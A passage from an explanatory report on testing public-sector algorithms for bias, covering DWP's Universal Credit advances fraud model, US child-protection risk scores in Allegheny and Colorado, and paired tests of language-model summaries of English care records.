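| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
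| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every ratio differs significantly from 1 except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. The clearest problem is with people aged 55 to 65. The model flagged them far more often than people aged 35 to 44 and was right about them far less often. DWP acknowledged that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for the older groups.

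The figure of 49.24, apparently the worst result, is for people aged 66 and over. They made up only 0.1 per cent of the data, because at that age people qualify for Universal Credit only through a partner or a transfer from the older tax credits. A model with so few examples of a group can easily flag that group's ordinary features as suspicious.

This ratio does, however, limit how high DWP's withheld selection rates could be. The model can't have flagged more than 100 per cent of the oldest group, so it flagged at most about 2 per cent of people aged 35 to 44 (100 divided by 49.24). The limit for people aged 55 to 65 is 2.80 times as high, or 5.7 per cent, and the remaining groups have lower limits. Overall, the model therefore flagged less than 6 per cent of requests. If the mix does resemble all requests, the model caught at most about 17 per cent of the fraud that caseworkers would have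 recognised (5.8 per cent times 2.9).

### When both ratios point the same way

DWP treats an outcome as "good" when a group's two ratios are both above 1 or both below 1. The idea is that a model should flag a group more often if fraud is more common in that group. But the hit rate measures fraud only among the people the model flagged, and it can be low because the model flags the wrong people.

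The results for couples show how the rule can fail. Suppose 10,000 single claimants and 10,000 couples request advances, the model flags 2 per cent of the single claimants, and a fifth of those flags are correct. DWP's ratios then give the figures for couples.

| | Single claimants | Couples |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 200 | 166 |
| Flagged and refused | 40 | 8 |
| Flagged and approved | 160 | 158 |

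Caseworkers refuse single claimants at five times the rate of couples, yet couples are checked needlessly almost as often. If more than about 21 per cent of the flags on single claimants were correct, couples would be more likely than single claimants to be wrongly flagged. DWP nevertheless took its results for couples as a sign that the model was "working effectively", because both ratios, 0.83 and 0.24, are below 1. If the model had flagged couples slightly more often than single claimants, with the same poor hit rate, DWP would have called the result inconsistent under the same rule.

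People who reported an illness also passed DWP's rule. With the same starting figures, the model would flag 74 of 10,000, and caseworkers would approve 66 of those. The model flags this group less accurately than other people, but so much less often that fewer honest applicants face a check.

### The outcome test

The outcome test, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on lending, is a standard way for economists to use hit rates as evidence of discrimination. If a bank demands more of minority applicants than of others, the minority borrowers it accepts should default less often. For fraud checks the reasoning is reversed, so if flags on one group are correct less often, the model may be flagging that group on weaker evidence.

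On this test, the model flagged couples, people who reported an illness and people over 55 too often. It probably flagged people under 35 too rarely, since their flags were correct more often than the comparison group's. The test found no problem for non-UK nationals, so its results differ from those of DWP's rule on nationality as well as on couples and illness.

The outcome test has a weakness: it usually compares averages for everyone flagged, when it should compare people just above the threshold. Suppose the model flags any request with at least a 4 per cent risk of fraud, and its estimates are exactly right. Of the 200 single claimants it flags, 50 have a 65 per cent risk, perhaps because organised fraudsters pose as single people, and 150 have a 5 per cent risk. All 166 couples it flags have a 5 per cent risk. Caseworkers would refuse about 40 single claimants and 8 couples, as in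 the table, even though the model applied the same threshold to everyone.

If the model applies a single threshold to accurate risk estimates, the threshold can't be higher than the average risk of the couples it flags. In the example, DWP would be delaying payments to people with about a 5 per cent chance of committing fraud. To use this defence, it would need to explain why such a low risk justifies a check.

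Equal average hit rates can also hide a double standard. Imagine that every UK national the model flags has a 20 per cent risk, while half the flagged non-UK nationals have a 35 per cent risk and half have 5 per cent. Both groups have a hit rate of 20 per cent, but the model has flagged some non-UK nationals at a risk too low to get a UK national flagged. DWP has the scores and the caseworkers' decisions, so it could compare hit rates among people with similar scores, especially near the threshold. It could also use the blind mix to check whether people with the same score just below the threshold had the same fraud rate in each group.

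### Nationality: equal hit rates, unequal burdens

The ratio of 0.97 means that a flagged non-UK national was about as likely to be refused as a flagged UK national, but not that honest people in the two groups faced the same risk of a check. If the model flags 200 out of 10,000 UK nationals, it flags 454 out of 10,000 non-UK nationals. With a hit rate of 20 per cent in both groups, it wrongly flags 160 UK nationals and 363 non-UK nationals, so the share wrongly flagged is 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals. Because fraud is rare, the false positive rate among honest applicants must also be more than twice as high.

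The COMPAS dispute raised the same problem. Northpointe treated equal hit rates as an answer to the charge of bias, whereas DWP counted nationality among the inconsistencies that retraining should reduce, even though the hit rates were equal.

DWP's legal description of the problem is weaker because it classes nationality as a characteristic that the Equality Act mentions but does not protect. The Act defines race to include nationality, so the ratio of 2.27 could be evidence in a claim of indirect race discrimination. DWP would then have to show that the model was a proportionate way to prevent fraud.

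### Why only age was tested

Age was the only protected characteristic that DWP tested, since applicants have to give a date of birth. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, and DWP uses the answers only if at least 70 per cent of people give one. Fewer than 70 per cent of the claimants flagged by the model did so, not counting those who chose "prefer not to say". DWP also asks claimants about illnesses, but it did not use their replies to test for disability bias because not every reported illness meets the legal definition of a disability. With only one protected characteristic, it could not test combinations of characteristics.

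DWP is right that missing answers can mislead. Suppose the model flags 1,000 people and 600 state their ethnicity, of whom 90 are Black. The true Black share of flagged people could be from 9 per cent, if none of the 400 who did not answer are Black, to 49 per cent, if all of them are. Even if 700 people answered, meeting the 70 per cent rule, and 105 of them were Black, the range would still run from 10.5 to 40.5 per cent. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, and DWP could have published a cautious estimate with the range.

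Estimating ethnicity from names, as in the American tax study, works badly if fraudsters apply under invented names. DWP could instead contact a random sample of the people it flagged and ask them again, which would cost little if the sample were small. Those who replied might still be unusual, but DWP could compare them with people who had answered the first time.

According to Trendall, Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used this to excuse itself from its legal duties. The assessment contains no plan for getting data on race, sex and disability. The equality duty does not require perfect data, but an authority that knows it has lacked this data for several years needs such a plan.

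### A refusal is not proof of fraud

Both the hit rates and the comparison with random selection count a caseworker's refusal as confirmed fraud. A caseworker may refuse an honest person whose documents look odd, or approve a skilled fraudster. These mistakes distort the comparison between groups if they are more common in one group than in another.

Hiding the source of a referral does not prevent this, because the caseworker can still see the applicant's details. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the honest non-UK nationals who reach them, but no honest UK nationals. If the measured hit rates are 20 per cent for UK nationals and 19.4 per cent for non-UK nationals, the true hit rate for non-UK nationals is about 15 per cent. The ratio between the two groups' rates falls from 0.97 to 0.76, outside the four-fifths limit.

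According to DWP, the same decisions also trained the model, because its target comes from past outcomes. If caseworkers used to be too suspicious of a group, the model could learn to flag that group more often, and today's caseworkers could then confirm the flags. DWP could look for such mistakes by having a second employee review a sample of refusals, or by counting how many refused applicants later received an advance. If second requests succeeded at a high rate, and more often in one group than another, that would suggest the first refusals were wrong.

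Fraudsters also lie about who they are. The table groups people by the age, nationality or family situation they claimed, which some of them may have invented. DWP stresses that a high ratio therefore does not show that real members of a group commit more fraud. That warning is fair, but honest members of the group still face more checks because their requests resemble the fraudulent ones.

### The department's defence

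DWP argues that it cannot ignore fraud, and that asking every applicant for evidence would delay many more honest people. The model lets it check a small number of riskier requests instead. A person always makes the decision, and the usual delay is short. These are substantial points, and no one has shown that the old appointments treated groups more equally. However, the disparity arises in the referrals, before a caseworker makes the decision, so approving a non-UK national's advance does not undo the extra check.

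The model's small savings weaken the case for it. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to the committee from the department's most senior official, puts the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refusals. DWP did not tell Trendall whether the model had saved more than it cost. Given the figures, Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project questioned whether the model was proportionate.

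DWP also says the model helped cut advances fraud by more than half. Schofield estimated the losses at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and zero to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so fraud may not have fallen between those years. Even if it did, the model's contribution would be unclear because DWP also introduced other controls. Schofield wrote that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests. The blind mix could provide a rough estimate, but DWP has published only the ratio of 2.9.

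Campaigners consider the whole system unacceptable. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and says that it profiled around a million people in a year. Most of them noticed nothing, since the model flagged only a small percentage. The stronger criticism is that DWP controlled the evidence, because it chose the measures, the rule for interpreting them and the figures to publish. Selman points out that people can complain and appeal when they are refused information under freedom of information law, but not when a department withholds the same information from the algorithm register.

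### Outside scrutiny in 2026

On 6 August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens who live in Britain under the Brexit agreements, closed its inquiry into the model. It had visited DWP and seen classified information. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model and that EU citizens are at no increased risk of disadvantage from it.

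The inspection gives some independent support to DWP's claim that nationality is not an input. But other inputs can act as proxies, and the model still flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. EU citizens are only part of this group, so their rate may be lower. The IMA published no figure that would settle this, and outsiders cannot check its conclusion because the evidence is secret.

DWP had promised in its 2025 assessment to retrain the model and then repeat the fairness analysis. Under its policy, a significant loss of performance or a disparity found in a fairness assessment is reason to retrain. Trendall understood in April 2026 that an "effectiveness assessment" due that year would give details of the changes. DWP wrote to Parliament about that assessment on 10 July. The Public Accounts Committee published the letter on 3 September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the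 Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

The following month the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of the referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures, but said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That statement is compatible with the advances model, which sends requests to a caseworker for review.

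DWP is now extending the approach to claims already in payment. UKAuthority reported that it had earlier piloted models for undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing costs. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department was testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether an existing claim is correct. Staff will again make all the decisions. A mistaken flag could do more harm here than in the advances system, because a review concerns the claimant's regular income rather than a single loan.

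## Child protection screening in the United States: how staff change a tool's disparities

DWP hides its model's rating from the caseworker who reviews a flagged advance. At several American child protection agencies, by contrast, staff see a family's risk score before they decide whether to investigate, and they can overrule it. A test of the score alone therefore doesn't show how the agency treats families. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, following the score alone would have produced a racial gap in investigations more than twice as large as the gap in the decisions staff made.

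### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County has used the tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Reports of abuse, as state law defines it, always lead to an investigation. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that the tool estimates the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built it for the county under contract. The tool uses earlier reports about the household, birth records, and data from the courts, the jail and other county systems, but not race. Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, and staff see only the highest score in the household.

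A caseworker gathers information about the report, recommends whether to investigate, and then runs the tool. A supervisor makes the final decision. If the score is above 17 and a child in the report is 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any exception. The investigators who visit the family do not see the score.

The first version, which the county replaced in November 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and it used records of public benefits. As in the tax case, removal is a debatable target because it depends on what the county and the courts decide as well as on what happened to the child.

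### The score alone and the staff's decisions

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the tool's first version, in use from August 2016 to May 2018. They compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more, a score the tool labels high-risk. That policy would have led to investigations of 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff investigated 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of 9 points.

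In April 2022 the county sent the researchers corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations and got these results:

| | Black children | White children | Gap in points | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 1.18 |
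| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.36 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 1.16 |

By the four-fifths rule, the tool's own recommendations fail, while the staff's decisions pass both before and after its introduction.

Part of the difference arose because staff investigated fewer of these children, 47 per cent in the corrected data compared with 59 per cent if they had followed the tool alone. If staff had reduced investigations by the same proportion in each group, the gap would have been about 14 points. The remaining difference, from 14 to 7 points, came from which children staff chose to investigate.

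Cheng and colleagues describe staff as reducing the tool's disparity, which is true of the totals. It does not follow that staff were more lenient towards Black families with the same recommendation. The original data allow a rough check:

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Tool would investigate | 71% | 51% |
| Of those, staff investigated | 69% | 65% |
| Of the others, staff investigated | 45% | 40% |
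| All children staff investigated | 62% | 53% |

Staff investigated Black children slightly more often whatever the tool recommended. The tool flagged far more Black children, but staff followed it only loosely, so the overall gap narrowed. Scores vary within each row, which may explain some of the remaining difference. But Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports in narrower score ranges and still found that staff investigated Black families more often in every range.

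The corrected data also reversed the finding on accuracy. The tool was more accurate than staff in the first analysis (51.0 per cent against 46.5 per cent) but less accurate in the second (48.4 per cent against 50.4 per cent). Neither comparison is reliable, because the decision to investigate can change the outcome used to judge that decision. A child whom nobody visits is probably less likely to enter foster care, so a decision not to investigate can look correct when it was wrong.

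### Why staff disagreed with the tool

In July 2021 the researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Staff said they judged each report as a whole and often thought the score gave too little weight to the current allegation. In one case, a family had the maximum score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating.

Nine of the 13 thought that the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, and too low if they did not. Five caseworkers also tried to allow for racial bias in who gets reported. One described a white boy who needed nine root canals but whose dentist had not reported the family. Staff often consulted one another on difficult cases, which may have corrected some individual biases.

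These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown staff the racial figures before asking about them, so staff may have been explaining a result they had just learned about.

For more than a year, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some reports, which provided better evidence on automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff's decisions moved closer to the tool's recommendations after its introduction, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The fault affected only a small share of reports, and most wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study could not show how staff would respond to a large or widespread error.

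Overrides can also increase a disparity. Cheng and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail hearings in which judges saw a risk score and a recommendation. The judges overrode the recommendations in ways that made their decisions more racially unequal than either the recommendations or judges' earlier decisions.

### Did the racial gap shrink after the tool arrived?

To judge whether introducing the tool helped, staff who had its score should be compared with staff who had none, rather than with the tool alone, because the county never let it decide alone. Findings on this comparison differ. In the corrected data of Stapleton and colleagues, the gap hardly changed, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors also found no effect on disparities. An evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford researchers found that the gap in investigations had narrowed but that the gap in accuracy may have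 widened.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used a longer period, from 2010 to September 2019, and nearly 80,000 reports. Before the tool, the county investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. After the county adopted the tool, the gap fell by 3.3 points. The longer period and the choice of unit may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier study. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports, while the earlier study counted children. They classed a report as Black if it involved at least one Black child.

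The yearly figures are less encouraging, because the gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then widened again. The improvement clearly lasted only among the highest scores, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, from 9.2, probably because of the default to investigate. This suggests the default changed decisions more than the score did.

A before-and-after comparison can confuse the tool's effect with other changes, such as new reporting rules. To reduce this problem, the researchers also used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county investigates all of them with or without the tool. Relative to those reports, the racial gap in child removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 0.1, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

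The gap seems to have narrowed partly because the county investigated more white families with high scores. That change makes treatment more equal without sparing any Black family an investigation. However, the share of all reports that led to an investigation with no confirmed allegation fell from 24.8 to 20.2 per cent for Black families and from 21.7 to 17.8 per cent for white families. The share of all reports that staff did not investigate, but after which a child entered foster care within six months, also fell in both groups. Two of the three authors built the tool and have a financial interest in a company that does similar work, so replication by others would be valuable.

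### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best way to separate a tool's effect from other changes is to randomly choose the cases in which staff can see its scores. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, did this in a trial covering 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. The first time someone reported a household, a computer randomly assigned it to a group whose scores staff could see or one whose scores stayed hidden. The household stayed in that group for any later reports.

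Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and decide which to investigate. Their tool, by the same developers as Allegheny's, also predicted removal within two years and gave scores from 1 to 20. It did not use race, ethnicity, disability or the current allegation. The tool scored a child who was later removed higher than one who was not about 76 per cent of the time. Staff did not have to consult it, but they recorded the score in their notes in 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

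To measure harm independently of the agency's decisions, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records. Children whose scores staff could see had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions with injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This difference narrowly missed the conventional cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by a statistically significant 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills detected no change in the number of children removed or reported again, but the trial was too small to rule out even a large effect on removals.

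The racial result is more striking but less certain. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 42.6 percentage points more likely than other children to be investigated when the score was hidden. Showing the score reduced that gap by 40.2 points. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from about 5 to 75 points. In the researchers' preregistered analysis, which used the full range of scores, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Across all children, the gap fell by an estimated 13 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 34 points to a rise of 8.

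Gaps in harm between groups also seemed to narrow, but the change was not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the study reported a highly significant combined result, which the researchers later traced to a software problem.

Staff did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores, when they could see the score. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new in the report. Meeting notes give this some support, since teams more often mentioned the family's structure and changes over time when the score was visible. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without the score, which suggests that teams were choosing cases better. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. The researchers cannot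 rule out that any score, whatever its value, would have prompted staff to think harder about a family's past.

Grimon and Mills could not legally include a third group in which the tool alone determined which children were investigated, so they simulated one. At the same overall investigation rate, using the tool alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than staff decisions did.

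*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second randomised trial, covering 4,752 reports in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

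### Disability and the records of public services

A county's tool can use only the records the county has. Suppose 100 parents in each of two neighbourhoods are treated for depression, all at public clinics in the poorer neighbourhood and all by private therapists in the richer one. The county's data would show 100 parents with depression in the poorer neighbourhood and none in the richer one. If the tool raises scores for such treatment, it raises them only for the poorer families. One Allegheny caseworker said that a family on welfare would score higher than "a comparable family who has private insurance".

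The county replied that receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 per cent of families. But a supervisor pointed out that other records, such as those on mental health or crime, might still raise the scores of people on benefits. Removing benefits data from the second version therefore did not rule out higher scores for them. Past investigations can also raise scores. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) warns that heavy surveillance of some families becomes part of the data, and a caseworker in Allegheny described a family that scored high again just after an investigation found nothing wrong.

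Disabled parents may be at particular risk because they often need public services. The Associated Press has reported that the Allegheny tool may flag parents with disabilities and that the Justice Department was scrutinising it, according to headlines listed on the website *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*. The main evaluations compare families by race, and the Colorado trial also compares them by ethnicity, sex and income, but none compares them by parents' disability. Testing for a disability disparity with the county's records would be difficult because a disabled parent who relies on private care might be recorded as not disabled. Surveying a random sample of reported families would avoid that problem.

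### What an agency needs to record

To find where a disparity arises, an agency needs to log the score, the decision and the later outcome for every case, and should also record the reason for any override. A tester can then compare how often the tool flags each group, how often staff reject those flags, and how often they investigate people the tool did not flag. The log should include the score staff saw. In Allegheny, Cheng and colleagues used recalculated scores, which sometimes differed from those on screen because of the technical fault.

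The outcome should ideally come from a source outside the agency, such as the Colorado hospital records, because removals and repeat reports partly reflect how closely officials and neighbours watch a family.

Random assignment works better by household than by day. In the Colorado study's setting, most reports concern families who have been reported before, so assigning each report separately would put many households in both groups. An agency that does not want to withhold a score permanently can introduce it one office at a time, in random order, and compare offices that have it with those still waiting. Either design needs enough people from the groups of interest. The Colorado trial would have needed roughly four times as many Black children to halve the width of the interval for the racial gap.

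### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Oregon stopped using its algorithm and California dropped its plans for one, both partly over concerns about racial equity. Since then, the evidence from trials has become more favourable. Grimon and Mills report that the Colorado county made its score available for all reports after the trial and that other agencies have adopted the tool.

On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County still describes the tool as in use. In 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues called the version introduced in 2019 the most recent, but their main data end in September 2019, about three months after its introduction. Their study therefore provides little evidence about how staff use that version or whether the racial gap has changed since then.

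## AI summaries of care records in England: testing language models by changing one attribute

Social care staff in England increasingly rely on language models to condense long case notes or turn recorded conversations into draft assessments. Unlike Allegheny County's risk scores for families, these summaries have no hit rates or false positive rates to compare. Testers can instead take a real record, change only the person's sex, have the model summarise both versions and compare the results. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with 617 records from London. Summaries by one of the four models tested, Google's Gemma, put less emphasis on women's health problems than on identical problems in men. Newer models have since superseded all four.

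### How a paired test works

Researchers call this method paired, or counterfactual, testing. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if, for every possible output y,

P(output is y, with the person's actual sex) = P(output is y, with the other sex and everything else unchanged).

The definition was easy to apply to its original subjects, such as insurance premiums, because two premiums are easy to compare. To compare two summaries, the tester has to decide which features of the text matter.

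Paired testing avoids two problems that affect tests of fraud models. The tester does not need true outcomes, so selective labels are not an obstacle. Differences in base rates cannot explain a gap, because each record is compared with a copy that differs only in the attribute being tested.

Chance is a bigger problem, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model mentions a fall in 80 per cent of its summaries, whatever the person's sex. In 16 per cent of pairs (0.8 × 0.2), only the man's summary will mention the fall, and in another 16 per cent only the woman's will. Nearly a third of pairs will therefore differ even though the model is unbiased, so one differing pair is weak evidence of bias. In 1,000 pairs, a tester would expect about 160 of each kind. If the fall appeared only in the man's summary 190 times and only in the woman's 130 times, chance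 would be an unlikely explanation, because with 320 differing pairs the standard deviation of either count is about nine.

### The London care records

Rickman started with records of 3,046 older people who received care from one London council between 2010 and 2020. The test used social workers' "pen portraits", short descriptions of a person's needs at the time of an assessment. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and removed duplicates. Rickman also excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the pronouns would not have produced a comparable case.

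Llama 3, a language model from Meta, corrected the spelling and punctuation and then wrote a version of each portrait with the sex changed. Rickman discarded any pair whose two versions differed in the number or length of their sentences, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". That left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women. The people described were 82.5 years old on average.

Four models summarised the portraits: Llama 3 and Gemma, both released in 2024, and two older models for comparison, Meta's BART and Google's T5, both from 2019. Each model summarised each version at six maximum lengths, which produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. Llama 3 had also prepared the texts on which it was tested. The matching check makes it unlikely that this explains its good result, but it would have been better to prepare the texts with a separate tool.

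### How the summaries differed

Rickman first used other software to compare sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the language is. That software can be biased too. One of the three programs considered rated the original portraits differently depending only on the person's sex, so Rickman dropped it and used the other two, SiEBERT and Regard.

A regression then separated the influences on each summary's rating:

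sentiment = baseline + model + sex + (model × sex) + maximum length + record + random error.

The "model × sex" term shows whether the effect of sex differs between models. SiEBERT scored BART's summaries 0.0094 lower for men than for women. For Gemma, the term subtracts another 0.033, for a total gap of 0.042. SiEBERT rates each sentence as either positive or negative, so Gemma's summaries had roughly four more positive sentences in every hundred for women than for men. Regard also rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive.

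Rickman also counted words on four themes (physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language) and compared the frequency of each word. Rickman accepted a difference in a word's frequency only if it passed two statistical tests, one of them adjusted for the thousands of words compared.

| | BART | T5 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiEBERT gap (women minus men) | 0.009 | −0.010 | −0.006 | 0.042 |
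| Physical health terms, women | 6,735 | 5,568 | 13,696 | 14,391 |
| Physical health terms, men | 6,734 | 5,640 | 13,618 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms, women | 1,608 | 1,426 | 2,930 | 3,351 |
| Mental health terms, men | 1,704 | 1,379 | 2,912 | 3,623 |
| Words used at different rates | 21 | 2 | 0 | 34 |

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Gemma used 5 per cent more physical health terms and 8 per cent more mental health terms for men than for women. The gap in physical health terms amounts to about one missing term in every five or six summaries of women. This is small on average but could matter a lot if the missing term is a diagnosis. In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that the man had received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", whereas the woman had "subsequent health complications".

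Gemma described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times, and used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It called men "disabled" 18 times and women once. Part of this difference is stylistic, because Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") but began a man's by describing the man. The word "able" was also more common for men, so the count for "unable" is not good evidence by itself that Gemma played down women's needs, and the missing diagnoses are stronger evidence.

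The extra detail about men might have been invented, so Rickman searched all the summaries for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original record. There were only 18 cases, 11 of them about women. Gemma had mostly left out facts about women rather than made up facts about men. Rickman also repeated the test on about 400 invented case notes and again found differences with Gemma and none with Llama 3.

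### From wording to care

Councils allocate care according to need, and care managers use written records to judge how much help someone needs and how quickly. Gemma summarised two versions of a record about an 84-year-old living alone, one about a man and one about a woman. It described the man as having a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, and the woman as independent and able to manage her personal care. A manager with several cases waiting might reasonably visit the man first. The more negative summary would then lead to more help, so a sentiment score does not show which sex is worse off.

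Rickman did not measure care decisions, so the study shows a risk of unequal care but does not show that any woman received less care. A social worker who meets a woman may notice what her summary omitted, but Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect visits to correct the problem entirely. The summary may also become part of the official record and influence later assessments.

An experiment could measure how the difference in wording affects decisions. Researchers would randomly give social workers one of the two summaries of a record and ask how soon they would visit and how many hours of care they would recommend. The researchers would first have to change the pronouns so that both summaries described a woman. Otherwise the experiment could not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the social workers' own attitudes to men and women.

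### What changing one attribute cannot test

Sex is the easiest characteristic to change, because usually only a few pronouns, titles and nouns indicate it. But testers have to change it throughout the record. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which tested language models' advice on how urgently patients need care, gives instructions for swapping sex that also cover shorthand such as "28F" and the separate gender field in an electronic record.

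Ethnicity may show in a person's name, first language, religion, diet and family history. Changing only the name can make the record contradict itself, but changing all of these details alters facts that should affect care, such as whether the person needs an interpreter. Disability is even harder to change because it is often the reason the record exists. If a tester deletes a woman's sight loss, her need for care changes too. A tester can partly solve this by adding a disability that should make no difference, such as mild hearing loss in a record about a broken hip, and checking whether the summary describes the hip as fully as before.

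A model may react to a particular name rather than to the sex or race it suggests. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a paired test of two models on emergency department triage, separates these effects. Its main comparison changes both the patient's sex and first name in 9,346 pairs. Another changes the sex but keeps the name, so that "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". A third replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another name from the same pool of Black women's names. If the advice changes as often in the third comparison as in the others, the tester has measured sensitivity to small edits rather than bias by sex.

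Some differences in how a model treats men and women are medically justified. *EQUITRIAGE* therefore leaves pregnancy and prostate complaints, among others, out of its pairs, and Rickman similarly removed records mentioning mastectomies. These exclusions make the comparison fair but leave the most sex-specific cases untested. In social care, those cases include domestic violence, where a poor summary could be dangerous.

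A paired test also cannot find bias that was already in the notes. If a social worker played down a woman's pain, both versions of her record would understate it. A model that omitted the delirium from both summaries would also pass, because the test measures equal treatment, not accuracy.

Results apply only to the model version, instructions and kind of record tested. Rickman's portraits were at most 500 words, whereas a full care record can cover decades. After the study appeared, Google pointed out that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. The newer version may be better or worse, and finding no bias in Llama 3 doesn't show that its successors are unbiased. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of research on older models, reports that 15 of the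 16 studies that tested for gender bias found it. Studies that find bias may be easier to publish, but the result is a good reason to test each new model.

### What English councils use

By August 2025, over half of England's councils used language models to support social workers, but it was unclear which ones, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025). Councils often buy a finished product whose supplier chooses the model. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) names Magic Notes, from Beam, and Minute, a government tool for councils. Lancashire County Council uses Microsoft's AI across social care, according to *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually* (Potter, 2026).

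Many of these products also record and transcribe conversations before summarising them. Transcription can introduce bias that a test on written records will miss, for instance if the software makes more errors with less common accents or speech patterns. To test for this, a council could have different speakers read the same script and compare the transcripts.

The fullest evidence on how social workers use the tools comes from interviews with 39 social workers and managers in 17 councils in England and Scotland, carried out by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that most councils' own evaluations concentrated on productivity, such as time saved on paperwork. One tool was already in use in 85 councils in early 2025. In *Scribe and prejudice* (2026),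 the institute's Imogen Parker wrote that councils had no detailed information on how the tools compare for bias or accuracy. Most evaluations in health care have a similar gap because they measure only time saved, according to Nuffield Trust's *Ambient voice technology in health care*.

Most of the social workers interviewed were enthusiastic about the tools, and Parker accepts that the output may be as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes. Councils rely on staff to catch mistakes, but some spent a few minutes checking a document and others hours. They had found serious errors, including false reports of suicidal thoughts. Parker thinks persistent gender bias would be harder to spot, and paired testing helps to explain why. A social worker sees only one summary of each person. If a woman has delirium and a chest infection, "health complications" is a true description, and the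 social worker can't tell from it that the model would have named both illnesses for a man.

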